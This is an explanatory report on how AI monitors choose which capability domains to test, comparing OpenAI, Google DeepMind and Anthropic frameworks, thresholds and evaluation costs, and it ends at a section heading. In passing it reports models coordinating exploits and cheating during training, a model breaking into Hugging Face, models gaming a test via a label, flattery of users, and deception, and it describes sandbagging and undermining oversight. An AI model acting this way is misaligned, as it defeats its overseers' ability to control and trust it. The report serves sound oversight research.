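# Choosing what to test in AI monitoring: named hazard domains or broad coverage

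## What AI monitoring measures, and the choice of where to look

AI monitoring measures what advanced AI systems can do, so that the people who build and govern them learn of a dangerous ability before it causes harm. Its main tool is the capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do in a given field. The test may be a few hundred questions on virology, a set of programs for the model to break into, or a laboratory trial in which some novices work with the model and others without it.

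Testers cannot check everything a large AI model might do, because it can attempt almost any task a person can describe and they have limited money, staff and time. They therefore group related tasks into capability domains, such as biology or cyber operations, that they test and report on together, and then choose among the domains. One approach, targeted testing, concentrates on the few domains that known routes to serious harm depend on. The other, broad sampling, spreads tests over many kinds of task in the hope of catching a danger that nobody has foreseen.

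### Who runs evaluations, and what the results decide

Developers test their own models, usually before release. Governments have set up institutes to do the same work, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Independent nonprofits also test models, such as METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk. Their independence is limited in practice because they need the developers' cooperation. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for.

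Monitoring results inform decisions about safeguards, release and further development. Most published company policies tie results to decisions through thresholds, which are capability levels set in advance that trigger a safeguard or a decision when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies and finds thresholds in nine. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level in some domain significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and the company must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

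In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability in cyber operations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, by the time GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3 the company had encrypted the model's files, begun monitoring all its tool use, and paused internal work that did not yet comply. Some results lead to smaller fixes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of a later model that, with its biological filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all.

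### Threat models and elicitation

A threat model describes a causal path from an AI capability to a harm, including who or what acts, the steps involved, the target, and the result. For example, someone with basic scientific training might want to grow a known pathogen and release it in a city. Their lab work fails, they ask a model what went wrong, and their next attempt succeeds. With the path written down, testers can see which step the model would make easier and build an evaluation around it. OpenAI assumes that a lack of hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so it tests its models on troubleshooting failed experiments.

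The meaning of a score also depends on the path. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous when it loosens a constraint on a particular actor. For example, an explanation of uranium enrichment may help a state that has centrifuges a good deal, but it does little for a person without them.

Scores depend heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, for example with tools, better prompts or further training. Safety training is one obstacle, because a refusal to answer looks like inability. On 60 multiple-choice questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the 80% expert baseline that OpenAI uses as its threshold for concern. But the model had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose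 to 90%, and the company used that figure.

The amount of computing a model can use during a test matters as much. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how models performed on cyber tasks when they could spend more tokens on each one. AISI rates the tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds four times in five. The leading models reached tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have reported much less capability, which is why OpenAI describes its own evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

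### The four hazards usually named

Company policies repeatedly list the same few hazards. A named domain is one that a monitor has chosen to test because a threat model points to it. Four such domains come up most often in discussion.

The worry about biological weapons is that a model could enable a novice to make a known pathogen, or an expert to design a new one. The physical work is still an obstacle. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 4 of 77 novices with AI models completed the core steps of producing a virus, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

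The cyberattack domain covers models that automate or strengthen attacks on computer systems, including systems that run power or water supplies. In this domain, a model can do all the work itself. In a supervised OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and built a working attack in 29 hours, then took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

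Autonomous replication means a model copies itself across servers, manages its own operation and earns the money to keep running. METR found it in fewer policies than the other three hazards, and some companies include it in a wider category such as loss of control.

Automation of AI research means that models do the work of expert researchers. This speeds up AI development and could make every other hazard arrive sooner. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI was already using AI this way while its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown. In November, OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High in this domain (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). Ten weeks earlier, GPT-6 Astra had been below that level.

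### Why one domain is a poor guide to the next

If all of a model's abilities improved together, monitors could give each new model one good general test and infer the rest. They already do this to some extent. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains that models expected to score well below the leaders on general reasoning tests usually don't undergo dangerous-capability tests. This inference is reasonable for weak models but much less reliable for models near the frontier. The Forum warns that two models can score similarly on general tests even when one has improved in a narrow area that matters for harm.

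Researchers call this unevenness the "jagged frontier". *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts the experiment behind the name, which involved 758 consultants. Those who used a model did much better on tasks within its ability and worse on a similarly difficult task outside it.

GPT-6 Astra is a current example of how the choice of test affects what monitoring finds. OpenAI gave Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 software targets modelled on parts of its internal systems and asked them to break in. Sol broke into one target and Astra into ten. OpenAI also asked both models to predict how well 1,100 altered versions of a viral protein shell would package genetic material, a proxy for skill in biological design. The score is a rank correlation, on which 1 means that the model put the versions in exactly the right order. Sol scored 0.529 and Astra 0.528, both below OpenAI's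 provisional threshold of 0.600. Anyone who looked only at the protein result would have seen almost no change between the two models and missed the increase from one successful break-in to ten.

CSIS suggests that AI has advanced faster in cyber operations than in biology because cyber operations take place entirely on computers and AI training favours skills that a machine can check, such as coding, while progress in biology depends on materials and experiments. Progress also varies within a domain. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra about three percentage points better than GPT-6 Astra at virology troubleshooting, but weaker on its test of molecular biology. Although "biology" is a convenient label for reporting, one biology test may miss a change that another would detect.

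### What monitors run short of

Expert time is the hardest resource to get quickly. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that tests of a specific obstacle to harm, such as laboratory skill, take from a few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold. It calls full simulations of a threat extremely resource-intensive and doubts that developers can run them on every model. Much of the work happens before testing begins. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the 322 questions in one test set that OpenAI uses, and SecureBio recruited 36 more experts to establish a human score. That work can't be reused to test a model in an unrelated domain, such as electricity grids.

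Outside testers also have little time with a model before release. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on November 6 and sent OpenAI its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model to the public on November 17. Testers need to have their tests ready beforehand, because three weeks leave almost no time to develop one for an unfamiliar domain.

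Computing costs have risen with the length of the tasks. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, cost $125,606 to run on nine models, or about $41 for each attempt at a task. The 125 tasks that at most one model could solve made up just over a third of the test but more than half of the cost. This is a problem for monitors, because new capabilities show up in tasks at the edge of a model's ability. Repeating tests costs more still. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one round of nine general benchmarks on nine models at about $40,000, and eight rounds, enough to tell a reliable success from a lucky one, at about $320,000.

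Finally, somebody has to read the results carefully. In one OpenAI protein test, each question offered five candidates, and the model was not supposed to know that exactly one was right. Staff who read the transcripts noticed that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". The scores alone would not have shown the problem, and OpenAI retired the test.

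### Which domains, how deeply, and what then

Arguments about AI testing often treat three decisions as one: which domains to test, how deeply to test each, and what to do with the results. A monitor can get one right and another wrong. CSIS, drawing on a timeline of a 2026 security incident, reports that OpenAI found models in training using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks. The company patched the immediate flaws and resumed training, and within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel. More testing would not have helped in that case, because OpenAI already knew about the problem.

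Choosing which domains to test, whether by targeted testing or broad sampling, also affects how deeply each can be tested, because breadth and depth draw on the same money. AISI's larger token budget was twenty times its smaller one, so at a fixed price per token one deep attempt can cost as much as twenty shallow ones. The value of the extra depth varies by domain. On AISI's cyber tasks, scores kept rising as the token budget grew, while on a benchmark of health questions every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. A broad programme of cheap tests can therefore give a fair picture of some domains and a falsely reassuring one of others, and the team may not know in advance which domains need deeper testing.

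Suppose a team has ten testing slots for a new model, each enough for one evaluation in one domain. The team has four named domains (biological weapons, cyberattack, autonomous replication and AI research) and can list forty others, from financial fraud to the control of industrial machinery. Under targeted testing, it uses all ten slots on the named domains, perhaps three each for biology and cyber and two each for the rest. Three slots in biology would cover a question set, a longer exercise with tools and a session with virologists, which is enough for a serious judgement about a threshold. The other forty domains go untested, so the team will not find out if the model has become dangerously good at controlling industrial machinery.

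Under broad sampling, the team draws ten of the 44 domains at random and spends one slot on each. Industrial machinery and biology now each have a 23% chance of being tested. About one draw in three includes none of the four named domains, and a single test may be too shallow to show what the model can do in a domain. The team could also split its slots, with two for each named domain and two for domains drawn from the other forty. It would then test all four hazards every time, though in less depth than if it spent every slot on them, and industrial machinery would have a 5% chance of being tested.

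## How threat models select the domains to test

A domain gets onto a list of named hazards because somebody has worked backwards from a harm to a skill that an AI model might supply, and from that skill to a test. A threat can drop out at any step.

### From a harm to a test

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes most of this route for cyber tests. The paper comes from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, which builds evaluations for AI developers and governments. It begins with the decision the test will inform, because that decision limits everything that follows. In its example, an official must decide whether an AI system can be released. The official cares about the coming year and a single jurisdiction, and fears that software developers with no security training could use the system to attack critical infrastructure. If the jurisdiction has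 no nuclear plants, nobody needs to write a scenario about one.

The next step is to define the harm scenario. Gekker and colleagues narrow their example to insiders, meaning developers who already work for an infrastructure operator. Suppose a developer at a water company wants to cut off a city's supply. The causal path is fairly short. The developer starts with a legitimate account on an office computer, gets from there to the machines that control the pumps, and runs harmful code on them for long enough to do damage.

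The bottleneck is the step at which the attacker would fail without help. This developer can program and knows the company's systems, so help with either adds little. As an employee, the developer also doesn't need to study the target from outside, as many attackers do. But the developer lacks the skill of moving from one system to another inside a network (lateral movement) while keeping the ability to run code. A model that supplied this skill would remove the bottleneck, so this is the capability to test. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* also prioritizes capabilities that cover the hardest part of the attacker's work or let the attacker operate on a much larger scale.

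Testers can't have a model attack a real water company, so they need a proxy task, a safe exercise that requires the same skill. Here it might be a simulated network in which the model starts on one machine and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from another while ordinary security software is running. Proxies are easy to get wrong. Gekker and colleagues discuss a simpler one, in which a model must find and use a flaw in some code. If the model saw the task in training, it may remember the answer. If someone has published the flaw, the model can look it up online. Cutting off internet access prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online.

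The threshold is the point at which the skill becomes dangerous. In the insider example, it could be the ability to write malicious code and move through the network in ways that standard security products would very probably miss. Below that level, the company's defences would usually stop the attack before it did harm. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat model and easy to resolve, so that experts reviewing the results can agree on whether the model has passed it. To meet that standard, their own example needs to replace "very probably" with a number, such as eight undetected runs in ten. Otherwise, the experts will argue about what the phrase means after the results are in, when the developer is waiting to release the model.

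The last step is to respond to the results. In the example, experts read them and decide whether to allow the release. A monitor could also choose a milder response in advance, such as restricting who may use the system for security work.

By this point, the official has narrowed a general worry about AI and cyberattacks to a test of one skill for one type of attacker. The test leaves out an outsider who needs help studying the target, because the official chose to focus on insiders. A model that fails the test could still help that outsider.

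### A threshold in use

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra is a real example of the later steps. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is at the Critical level in cyber operations if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Nobody can safely test these abilities on real critical systems, so OpenAI started with proxies.

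OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that test material might have leaked into the model's training data, a problem called contamination, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

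The Critical threshold mainly concerns unknown flaws, but both benchmarks start from known ones, so security experts led further tests. Astra broke into a browser. It also found several unknown flaws in a well-defended operating system and combined them to take full control of it. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

The response had begun more than three weeks earlier. The framework's guideline for a Critical model was to halt further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company tightened its controls while the Critical level was still a possibility. Acting this early is sensible when a test gives only a lower bound on ability.

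The threshold was loose because it refers to "many" critical systems without giving a number. The expert tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system, so the company had to judge on all the available evidence, as the framework allows. A fixed number would have left less room for dispute, but testers would have needed longer to reach a finding.

### OpenAI's five criteria

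Before a company can set a threshold in a domain, it has to decide that the domain deserves one. OpenAI published its criteria in April 2025, in version 2 of its framework. It calls a domain that passes a Tracked Category, and it commits to measuring these at every release the framework covers. The risk must meet five conditions:

- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm.
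- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the threat model ends in the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or in hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor, using the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

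OpenAI tracks three domains on this basis: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The last three conditions describe the harm and would exclude, for example, a slow rise in online fraud that banks can learn to counter. The first two are more troublesome because they depend partly on what the testers know.

An unlisted threat is a route to serious harm that lies outside every named domain, whether or not anyone has thought of it. OpenAI's "plausible" condition requires a causal path from a capability to a harm. If nobody has thought of a threat, nobody can describe its path, so it can't meet the condition, however likely it is. A general expectation that a powerful new technology will do serious damage in some unforeseen way doesn't meet the condition either, even though it is quite plausible in the ordinary sense.

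The "measurable" condition excludes hazards that have no test, most clearly nuclear weapons. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, because much of the necessary expertise is secret and the law restricts access to information and equipment. Without a good test, the severity of a nuclear attack is not enough to put it on the tracked list. The condition makes sense because a threshold can't trigger anything if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it. However, it also makes the attention a danger receives depend on whether a test exists, and a domain may lack a test only because nobody has funded one.

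OpenAI has a second tier that deals with part of this problem. Its Research Categories are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the five conditions. There are five of them:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or performing differently in tests than in real use, so that the test results mislead;
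- autonomous replication and adaptation;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

For hazards in the second tier, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better tests and publish summaries where it can. An internal group of company leaders receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the framework. A hazard can therefore enter this tier with an unfinished threat model or no rigorous test, but someone must still have named it.

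The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. He favours treating unknown unknowns as a threat category, without having to identify them first. The framework would then formally cover such threats, but OpenAI would still need a way to search for them, because a test built around a known path to harm won't find them.

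OpenAI intends to revise the framework, whose five criteria date from April 2025, well before the current generation of models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, called for an approach that goes beyond the current version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that a rewrite was under way, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not published a successor by early December, so the five criteria still apply.

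OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI uses it alongside the Preparedness Framework, not as a replacement. It covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's and includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI therefore has two lists of serious risks, and the hazards on each depend partly on how much harm counts as serious.

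### Google's capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs models from the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also starts from the main foreseeable causal paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. Google then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need on those paths, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. It has defined these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research.

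The word "minimal" matters because a model can be dangerous without helping with every part of an attack. Suppose an attack requires planning, materials and technical skill, and the attacker already has the first two. A model that supplies only the technical skill is enough to complete the attack. If Google set the level at the ability to help with all three, that model would fall below it.

Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations to see how close a model is to a Critical level. These evaluations test the specific scenarios in its threat models. Google also sets alert thresholds, designed to flag a model that may reach a Critical level before the next full assessment. Models can improve between assessments, so an alert triggered only at the Critical level could come too late.

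On April 17, 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. One, for weapons of mass destruction, applies when a model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks at that lower scale. The other, for stealth and situational awareness, applies when a model can discover and use details of its own deployment and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

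At a Tracked level, Google must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. At a Critical level, it must also produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The new levels cover weaker models and smaller harms within Google's existing fields of concern, but they don't make threats outside those fields easier to detect.

### Why Anthropic tests AI research first

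Sometimes one threat model covers more domains than a company is ready to test. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026), Anthropic raises the concern that AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now its evaluations for this threat cover only AI research.

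Anthropic gives three reasons for focusing on AI research. It probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, it is easier to assess than research in other fields, and faster AI research could make every other threat develop very quickly.

The point about acceleration is the strongest of these. A model that speeds up battery research mainly affects energy, while one that speeds up AI research could lead within months to models that are better at biology, cyberattacks and weapons design. Models' current strengths are a reason to expect danger in AI research earlier than elsewhere. Ease of assessment lowers the cost of a test but has no bearing on how dangerous the field is. A monitor with limited money can fairly consider cost, but a company that considered nothing else would test whatever was convenient. AI abilities are also uneven, so slow progress in automating AI research would not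 rule out fast progress in automating weapons research.

Google's framework helps explain why AI research is easier to assess. When Google tests for misuse, it has to allow for outsiders who may put more effort into elicitation than its testers do. It doesn't expect outsiders to work harder than Google at using AI for machine-learning research, so it can also learn from its own experience of using AI this way. An AI company has no similar experience of what its models do for a weapons laboratory.

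Anthropic's threshold relies on this inside view. The company will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons probably related to automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, the effective scale of AI systems would grow by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At the doubled pace, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

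Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would otherwise expect and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. This makes the threshold reasonably concrete, but much of the acceleration may have happened before the company can confirm it. Anthropic accepts that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for lighter safeguards may be sensible.

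### The case for concentration

All three companies reserve their most demanding tests for a short list of domains. The argument for this has four premises, some better supported than others.

OpenAI says at the start of its framework that it believes severe harm comes from only a few domains. This belief has some support. To kill thousands of people, an individual or small group needs something that multiplies their effort, such as a pathogen that spreads or software that copies itself, and most skills don't provide that.

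The main objection is that monitoring can detect only the harms that people have modelled. Specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity will tend to list biological and cyber threats. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose many varied entries suggest a much wider range of risks. A defender of the premise can reply that the entries overlap, and that many of the risks people associate with AI, such as biased decisions, fall well short of mass death. This reply doesn't address the concern that the list reflects its writers' specialties. The list could be short because few severe threats exist or because people have thought of only a few of them.

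**Shallow tests understate what a model can do.** In AISI's cyber tests, for example, results improved greatly with a larger token budget. Proper elicitation takes so much work that few monitors could do it in forty domains. OpenAI aims to test at the highest system settings, with a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best available supporting software. If it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it may also have to train the model further to see what an attacker could get from it.

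Critics can answer that a quick test only has to show which domains deserve a closer look, not measure a model's full ability. OpenAI works this way inside its Tracked Categories. It runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, with scores set in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold, and it can order a "deep dive" with experts when it needs more evidence. Defenders can reply that OpenAI can interpret its quick tests because it has studied these domains in depth. In an unfamiliar domain, a low score might reflect either a weak model or a weak test.

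A high score on a shallow test is more informative than a low one. If a model does something plainly dangerous in a ten-minute exercise, it has the ability, and more elicitation can only reveal more of it. Shallow tests are therefore still useful for raising an alarm, even though they can miss abilities, which is a good reason to distrust an all-clear based on them.

**Developers can set a threshold and a safeguard only for a threat they have modelled.** To choose safeguards, OpenAI first identifies how a harm could occur in a particular deployment, then selects a protection against each route and decides how to measure whether it works. A filter can block dangerous questions about pathogens because someone knows which questions are dangerous. When a test produces a surprising score that isn't tied to a threat model, the people monitoring the system have no obvious next step.

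OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is evidence against the strict version of this premise. OpenAI says that after the Hugging Face break-in it began to require monitoring for evaluations and for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from rewards. The rule applies whenever a model with at least the general capability of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, regardless of its score in biology, cyber or any other domain. The monitors look for signs such as unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour. Isolating a model from the internet also protects against harms that nobody has described in detail.

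These measures are expensive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. They also still depend on a threat model, but only a rough one, in which an AI system acts outside its instructions. Broad safeguards like these can begin before anyone has traced the full path from a capability to a severe harm, which precise safeguards require.

Testing a domain in depth may require virologists, a laboratory trial or people who can attack a well-defended operating system, and these specialists can't do one another's work. A team that keeps to a few domains can also reuse its tests and apply what it learned from testing one model to the next.

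A shortage of experts raises the cost of testing a domain but does not make the domain less dangerous. A monitor that lets its current staff decide what to test will keep testing what they already know. Monitors can hire specialists by the job from firms such as Irregular, but recruitment takes time, and a monitor needs some idea of the threat before it knows whom to hire. Specialisation is a constraint in the three weeks that outside testers may have with a new model. It is much less of one over a year or two, because the monitor can recruit people for a domain it has neglected.

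### What Google's acceptance rule assumes

The case for concentrating tests on named domains is about where to spend money, but Google also uses its list to judge safety. Under its framework, a model that reaches none of the Tracked or Critical levels poses an acceptable risk for further development and deployment. Google reasons that such a model should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to "significant or severe risk scenarios".

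The strength of this inference depends on which scenarios the phrase covers. If it covers only those that Google has analysed, the reasoning is good, provided the levels and tests are accurate. Google defines each level as the minimum that the analysed paths require, so a model below it can't contribute much to them. But releasing a model exposes people to severe harm from any source, so the rule can support a release decision only if the paths outside the list also add little risk.

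A simple sum makes the premise exact. Let *L* be the expected harm from a model through all the listed paths, *U* the expected harm through all the others, and *A* the most that a company is willing to accept. The release is acceptable only if

*L* + *U* ≤ *A*.

Results below every level are evidence that *L* is small. They provide little evidence about *U*, unless the model is so weak in general that it is unlikely to be dangerous anywhere. If the limit is 10 units and the tests indicate a listed harm of 2, the company still needs reason to think that the unlisted harm is no more than 8. The list can omit any number of minor paths and still be complete enough if their combined harm stays within that margin, but a single severe omission could exceed it.

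Other industries have had more success with the same problem. Jackson and colleagues describe the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which used fault trees to estimate the probability of a nuclear accident. A fault tree begins with an event such as damage to the reactor core and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. A threat model works back from a harm in a similar way. Fault trees suit reactors because engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor fails. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of frontier AI, which has general-purpose abilities and operates in open-ended settings. Gekker and colleagues recommend starting from threat models but concede that listing all of them in advance is often unfeasible.

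Monitors can still make omissions less likely. Jackson and colleagues discuss a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that replaces the usual attack stories with a systematic search. Assessors review a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the actions it can take and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system's features and backward from possible harms. This should catch some threats that a meeting of specialists would miss, though assessors can overlook a danger that fits none of their categories.

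Google doesn't regard its list as final. It continues to look for other risk domains, learns from monitoring after release and reviews the framework at least once a year. If that work is thorough, it gives some support to the missing premise. But under the acceptance rule, a model passes if it stays below the listed levels, no matter how thoroughly Google has searched for other dangers. A sounder rule would also require a recent search outside the list that found nothing serious.

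## How the named domains have changed, and which problems they caught or missed

Google's acceptance rule relies on a list that Google has revised three times since 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic have revised theirs too.

### The lists from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the earliest of the three lists in September 2023, in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It covered catastrophic misuse and autonomous replication. Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* named four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to cross, and it called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive".

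Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) also had four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It mentioned AI that acts against people and the remaining CBRN threats as candidates for later versions, and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) included both nine months later. That September, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a new domain, harmful manipulation, which had not been among those candidates.

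| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | Anthropic | Lists catastrophic misuse and autonomous replication | First list |
| Dec 2023 | OpenAI | Lists cyber, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy | Smallest set of tripwires for foreseeable catastrophes |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Lists autonomy, biosecurity, cyber and machine-learning research | Early research pointed to these domains |
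| Oct 2024 | Anthropic | Adds AI research; downgrades replication to a checkpoint | The checkpoint prompts more testing and preparation |
| Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind | Widens biosecurity to CBRN; adds deceptive alignment; drops autonomy | Prepares for models that undermine human control; main text gives no reason for dropping autonomy |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Splits the AI research threshold in two | Each level gets its own safeguards |
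| Apr 2025 | OpenAI | Drops persuasion; splits autonomy, keeping self-improvement in the top tier and moving replication to the lower one; moves nuclear and radiological risk to the lower tier | Persuasion falls short of severe harm; threat models for replication are immature; nuclear work needs classified access |
| Sept 2025 | Flynn and colleagues (Google) | Adds harmful manipulation; extends AI research rules to misaligned models | Builds on Google's research into manipulation; models might resist correction or shutdown |
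| Apr 2026 | Flynn and colleagues (Google) | Adds Tracked levels below the Critical ones | Spots less extreme risks sooner |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Publishes a second list that includes harmful manipulation and loss of control | Legal duties in California and the EU |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Policy in force covers automated research in several fields but tests only AI research | AI research is easier to assess and could speed up other threats |

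Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies downgraded or dropped autonomous replication. Google had warned in its 2024 version that the risks would be large and hard to predict, because a model that can replicate could do harm in many ways. That makes replication a poor fit for a method that starts from a specific causal path. OpenAI also defined replication narrowly in 2025, excluding cases where the model uses an ability from a Tracked Category. A model that hacks into servers to copy itself would therefore count mainly as a cyber risk, so part of the downgrade is a change in classification.

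Google added nuclear weapons to its misuse domains in February 2025, but within ten weeks, in April, OpenAI moved them to its lower tier.

A developer can also downgrade a hazard without removing it from the list. In February 2025, Google DeepMind set a Critical level for deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In April 2026, Google defined its Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness in almost the same terms, but did not require a safety case for it.

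### What disagreement between the lists shows

The clearest disagreement is over persuasion. In 2023, OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort and that a model could do it with almost none. OpenAI would rate a model High if it was as persuasive as someone who can change the course of a whole country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

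In April 2025, OpenAI decided that the risks of persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It continued to ban the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations. Five months later, Google set a Critical level for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale.

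If both companies were asking whether manipulation by AI can cause severe harm, then either Google is wrong to test for it or OpenAI is wrong to leave it out. The disagreement does not show which company is right.

The companies may also have been asking different questions. OpenAI's May 2026 list, which has a much lower bar for harm, includes harmful manipulation. But OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. An influence operation involves many accounts and messages, so testing one model in isolation may reveal little about it. On this view, a company can take manipulation seriously and still leave it out of its pre-release tests. METR also notes that each company's policy reflects a distinct approach to managing risk, so a missing entry does not always mean the company overlooked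 the hazard.

It is tempting to treat agreement as a sign that the lists are complete. Biologists use a similar idea to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and later take a second catch. If the two catches are independent, the estimated total is the first catch times the second, divided by the number of marked fish in the second. OpenAI has three Tracked Categories and Google has Critical levels in four domains. Three domains appear on both lists, so the estimate is

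3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4.

Google has already named four, so by the formula, none appear to be missing. The formula gives this result whenever one list contains the other, however, and the lists are not independent. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria and that some of its own procedures parallel Anthropic's. The companies also consult many of the same kinds of specialist. If nobody at the companies or among those specialists has thought of a threat, it will be missing from every list, so comparing the lists won't reveal it.

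### Four problems, sorted by two questions

Looking at the problems that actually occurred is a better test of the named domains than comparing lists of them. For each problem, it helps to ask whether it fell in a named domain and whether the company found it before release or learned of it afterwards from the harm it caused.

| Problem | In a named domain? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's cyber ability, August 2026 | Yes | Tests before release |
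| Surge in software flaws found with AI, 2026 | Yes, but OpenAI's lowest cyber level in 2023 left out flaw-finding | Effects after release |
| GPT-4o's flattery of its users, April 2025 | No | Users' experience after release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, September 2026 | Only in OpenAI's lower tier | Tests before release |

### Astra and the cyber threshold

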